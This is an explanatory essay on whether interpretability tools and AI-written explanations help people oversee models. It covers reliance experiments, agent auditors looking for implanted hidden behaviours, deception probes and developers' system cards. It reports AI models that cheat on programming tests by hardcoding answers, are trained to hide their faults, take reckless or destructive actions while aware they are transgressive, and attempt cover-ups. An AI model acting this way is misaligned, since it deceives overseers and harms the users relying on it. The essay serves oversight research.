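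Trust affects a decision when people act on it by following the AI's advice. Following advice more often can leave decisions no better, because it matters which advice people follow. Suppose a share $a$ of an AI's predictions is right, and people follow a share $r_1$ of the right predictions and $r_0$ of the wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so their accuracy is

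$$a\,r_1 + (1-a)(1-r_0)$$

and an explanation changes it by

$$a\,\Delta r_1 - (1-a)\,\Delta r_0$$

For example, suppose an AI is right 70 per cent of the time. If an explanation raises the share of right predictions that people follow by 3 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 7, the change in their accuracy is $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 7 = 0$ percentage points. People rely on the AI more but are right as often as before.

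Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment with 320 people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked half of them to judge whether a student would pass a course and the other half whether a person earned more than a set income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some got no explanation of the prediction, while others read the model's reasons for it in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

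The AI's reasons made no detectable difference to people's accuracy. The researchers had expected more persuasive reasons to make people less accurate, but the results did not clearly show this. However, people who read neutral reasons followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. Extremely persuasive reasons had a weaker effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

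Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the extra reliance among those who read reasons came largely from following wrong predictions. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests of accuracy, which stayed flat, and overall reliance, which rose. It fits the earlier finding that the layouts of an AI's reasoning people trusted most were not those where they found errors best.

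Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Most overseers wait much longer for this feedback, and some never get it, so the participants had an unusually good chance to learn when to doubt the AI. However, the three kinds of explanation were similar in length, so the study did not test brevity. GPT-4o's reasons were also prose it wrote about its prediction, rather than explanations derived from its internal activity.

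### AI agents as auditors

A person who has learned the answer to a blind audit can't take it again, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use software tools. It can start afresh as many times as an experiment needs.

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 language models for agents to audit. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

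The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Audits that found the behaviour |
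|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the first words of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

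The three best tools used only the model's outputs. Tools that used its internals helped with some models. When the researchers had implanted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker method to prevent confessions, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference when the behaviour came from example conversations. With the stronger method, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points.

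Tools that examine a model's internals had one of their better results with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users brought up specific laws. Without extra tools, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the behaviour in eight, because active features related to regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that used only the model's outputs each led to 15 successes.

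Sheshadri and colleagues call their main finding a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that tools which produced accurate clues when tested alone often did not help the agent. They describe three causes:

- Agents did not use good tools enough. In two-thirds of the audits that offered a basic tool for having the model continue a text, the agent never tried it.
- Misleading results distracted them. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads.
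- Agents failed to turn clues into the right guess. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed an item for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

The last two causes relate to compression. The raw output of the internal tools was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers filtered it in several stages. For the sparse autoencoder, they kept only the places in a text where the active items shared a theme. The filtered output was short enough to read, but the autoencoder still gave little benefit on average. Someone reading a short list of clues still has to work out what the clues have in common and which question to ask next.

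These results may understate what internal tools can do for a better auditor. Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The results may also overstate how well any tool would work on an ordinary model, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that are unusually easy to find. Allowing ten guesses also made success easier, but an overseer given ten possible faults would still have to find out which one was real.

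### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had implanted. Its system, CHIVE, looks for surprising answers that ordinary models give to real users' requests. An AI investigator then edits the request in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program that contained this function:

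```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10 and rounds down, which gives a whole number from 0 to 9. It then adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made a similar mistake, in 26 of 30 answers.

The names "max" and "min" suggest that the function returns something between its two inputs, but the arithmetic does something else. To test whether the names misled Gemma, the investigator replaced them with "a" and "b" and left the calculation unchanged. Gemma's error rate on the range fell from 87 to 3 per cent (one of 30 answers). The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

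The researchers use thousands of such experiments to test explanations. A second AI agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the inputs, and estimates the chance that the edit will change the behaviour. The researchers already know the answer from running the edited conversation. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less.

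Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active dictionary items at a token, each with a short label.

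None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers still found no improvement after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

The agents did use the tools. Sometimes the output revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but in other cases it missed the relevant information or misled the agent. It usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but did not connect them. An AI judge found an explicit statement of cause in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the random-number example, a description might mention the names and the range without stating that the names led Gemma to the wrong range.

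More text would not necessarily have supplied the connection. An agent that used the sparse autoencoder to its limits, asking about 32 tokens in each of five calls, would get 15 labels for each token, or $5 \times 32 \times 15 = 2{,}400$ labels for one question. Even when the description of each token is short, the whole explanation can be long and still not include a cause.

The result contrasts with *Activation Oracles* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In that paper, the oracles were better than other internal tools at recovering secrets that researchers had trained models to keep, and in two of three tasks they did at least as well as the best methods based on outputs. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because of where the cause was. A secret word that a model has learned to hide may show up in its internal activity and stand out there because it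 appears nowhere in the conversation. In the random-number example, the cause was visible in the user's own code, and the difficulty was in recognizing that it mattered.

In four published cases, the natural-language autoencoder suggested a cause for a strange behaviour. A capable language model could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. This makes it less convincing to defend internal tools, as their defenders often do, by saying that they are better at suggesting ideas than at settling which idea is right. However, four cases can't show that the tools never suggest anything new.

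The study also has limits. No human overseer took part. People don't need to predict the effect of an edit if they can make it, so success on the test would matter mainly as a sign that a tool could be trusted on questions nobody can check. All three tools describe a model's activity, whereas a minimal circuit also describes connections between components and so might supply the missing cause. The researchers suggest that finding this cause could require access to a model's weights or circuits. But the behaviour in the example was an error, and circuits have often failed to reproduce a model's errors, so a circuit might also fail here.

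### Circuits of different sizes

No published controlled trial appears to have compared the oversight decisions people make with circuits of different sizes. The claim that smaller circuits help people oversee AI therefore relies on indirect evidence from studies of other explanations, readers or tasks.

Researchers have mostly worked on producing explanations of circuits. *ADAG* (2026) notes that a circuit still takes much work to interpret after it has been found and verified. ADAG groups components that play similar roles and uses software to write the interpretation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines whether AI agents can explain circuits, which is a separate question from whether people make better decisions with the explanations.

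AI systems increasingly check these explanations as well. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 dictionary items, and researchers often inspect only about a hundred by hand. Language models label the rest, and other language models score the labels. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that directs human experts to the labels that most need checking, and tried it with three experts on 16,384 items. A reader of a circuit diagram made from such items may be relying on labels that no person has checked.

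A direct trial would be feasible. Researchers could ask people whether to release each of several models, some with known faults and some without. All three groups of participants would see the same test results, but one would also see a small circuit and another a larger circuit of the same behaviour. If 60 per cent of people decided correctly with one circuit and 70 per cent with the other, a trial with about 350 people per group, each making one decision, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This is far more people than the four teams in the 2025 audit, but close to the size of several experiments on simpler explanations.

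### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already report internal evidence in the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's 2026 documents give some idea of how much that evidence counts and how it looks to readers.

In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to its *System Card* (2026). The company found this skill by testing the model, so behavioural evidence seems to have been enough for the most important decision about it. Anthropic also spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use an early version widely. The card devotes more than 30 pages to analyses of the model's internals, including during overly aggressive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing.

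In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. The *System Card* (2026) for these models is more than 300 pages long, and about 20 of those pages cover the models' internals. The executive summary gives the main finding about internals in part of one sentence. It reports that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, as it sometimes does, it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

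That sentence is a highly compressed explanation. A reader who knows how researchers measure internal activity might ask how often they found this, how they recognised awareness and how reliable the method is. Other readers may picture a person who knows they are doing wrong. The summary omits how the finding affected the decision to release the model.

For the first 16 days, before it was corrected, the same summary described the risk from misalignment as "low", while the detailed section described it as "very low". Someone who read only the summary would have come away with a higher risk level than someone who read the whole document.

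Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 instead argues from a series of claims, one of which is that an assessment of the model found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. That assessment used interpretability along with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. Combining imperfect evidence in this way is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether the conclusion would have been different without interpretability.

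All three documents present internal evidence as part of a written argument. The people who approved the releases may have seen more than the company published, including charts or circuits. Karvonen and colleagues observe that system cards tend to use internal tools for questions that have no known answer, such as whether a model suspects, without mentioning it, that it is being tested. The cards usually hedge those findings because nobody knows how far to trust them.

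### The argument from governance

Although the benefits of internal evidence are uncertain, Seth and Sankarapu argue that some of the claims in AI laws and policies can't be verified without it. They reviewed 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments and found that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. Developers mostly provide behavioural tests. These work well for showing that a model has some ability or treats groups of people differently, but a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model that has none.

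Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. After a model passes its tests,

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{none} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hidden})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{none})} \times \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{none})}$$

If models with and without a hidden objective are both certain to pass the tests, the first fraction on the right equals 1. Passing is then no evidence of whether a model has a hidden objective, however many tests there are.

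The argument is valid, but it is strongest for a model that hides its objective perfectly. Behavioural tests can still provide evidence about a model that sometimes reveals its objective. Suppose the tests would expose 58 per cent of hidden objectives, the best rate in AuditBench, and would never raise a false alarm, although AuditBench did not measure false alarms. An overseer who initially saw a 10 per cent chance of a hidden objective should then lower that estimate to about 4.5 per cent if the model passes. That is useful, but probably not enough for someone responsible for a very dangerous system.

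Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap, and they don't propose making it a legal requirement now. They want laws to limit reliance on behavioural tests, and they want developers to let outside evaluators examine models' internals under existing voluntary agreements. Independent evaluators generally lack that access now.

More seriously, internal evidence can also look reassuring when something is wrong. The tools have done best on faults that researchers implanted, and did not help with the natural behaviours in CHIVE. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. A regulator who accepted a neat circuit as proof that a model has no hidden objective would make much the same mistake as one who accepted clean test results as proof.

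Existing law does little to ensure that explanations help overseers. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee certain systems be able to "correctly interpret" their output, but it does not specify how accurate the interpretation must be or how to check it. A developer could arguably comply by highlighting the words that influenced an answer, even if this did not help the overseer.

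Overseers may be able to act on some internal evidence, such as a warning from a linear probe, without understanding the mechanism behind it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

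Overseers would still need to know how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 responses the probe would correctly flag at least 95 and wrongly flag about 999, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Overseers who know this can use the flags to choose which responses to investigate, but should not treat a single flag as proof of deception.
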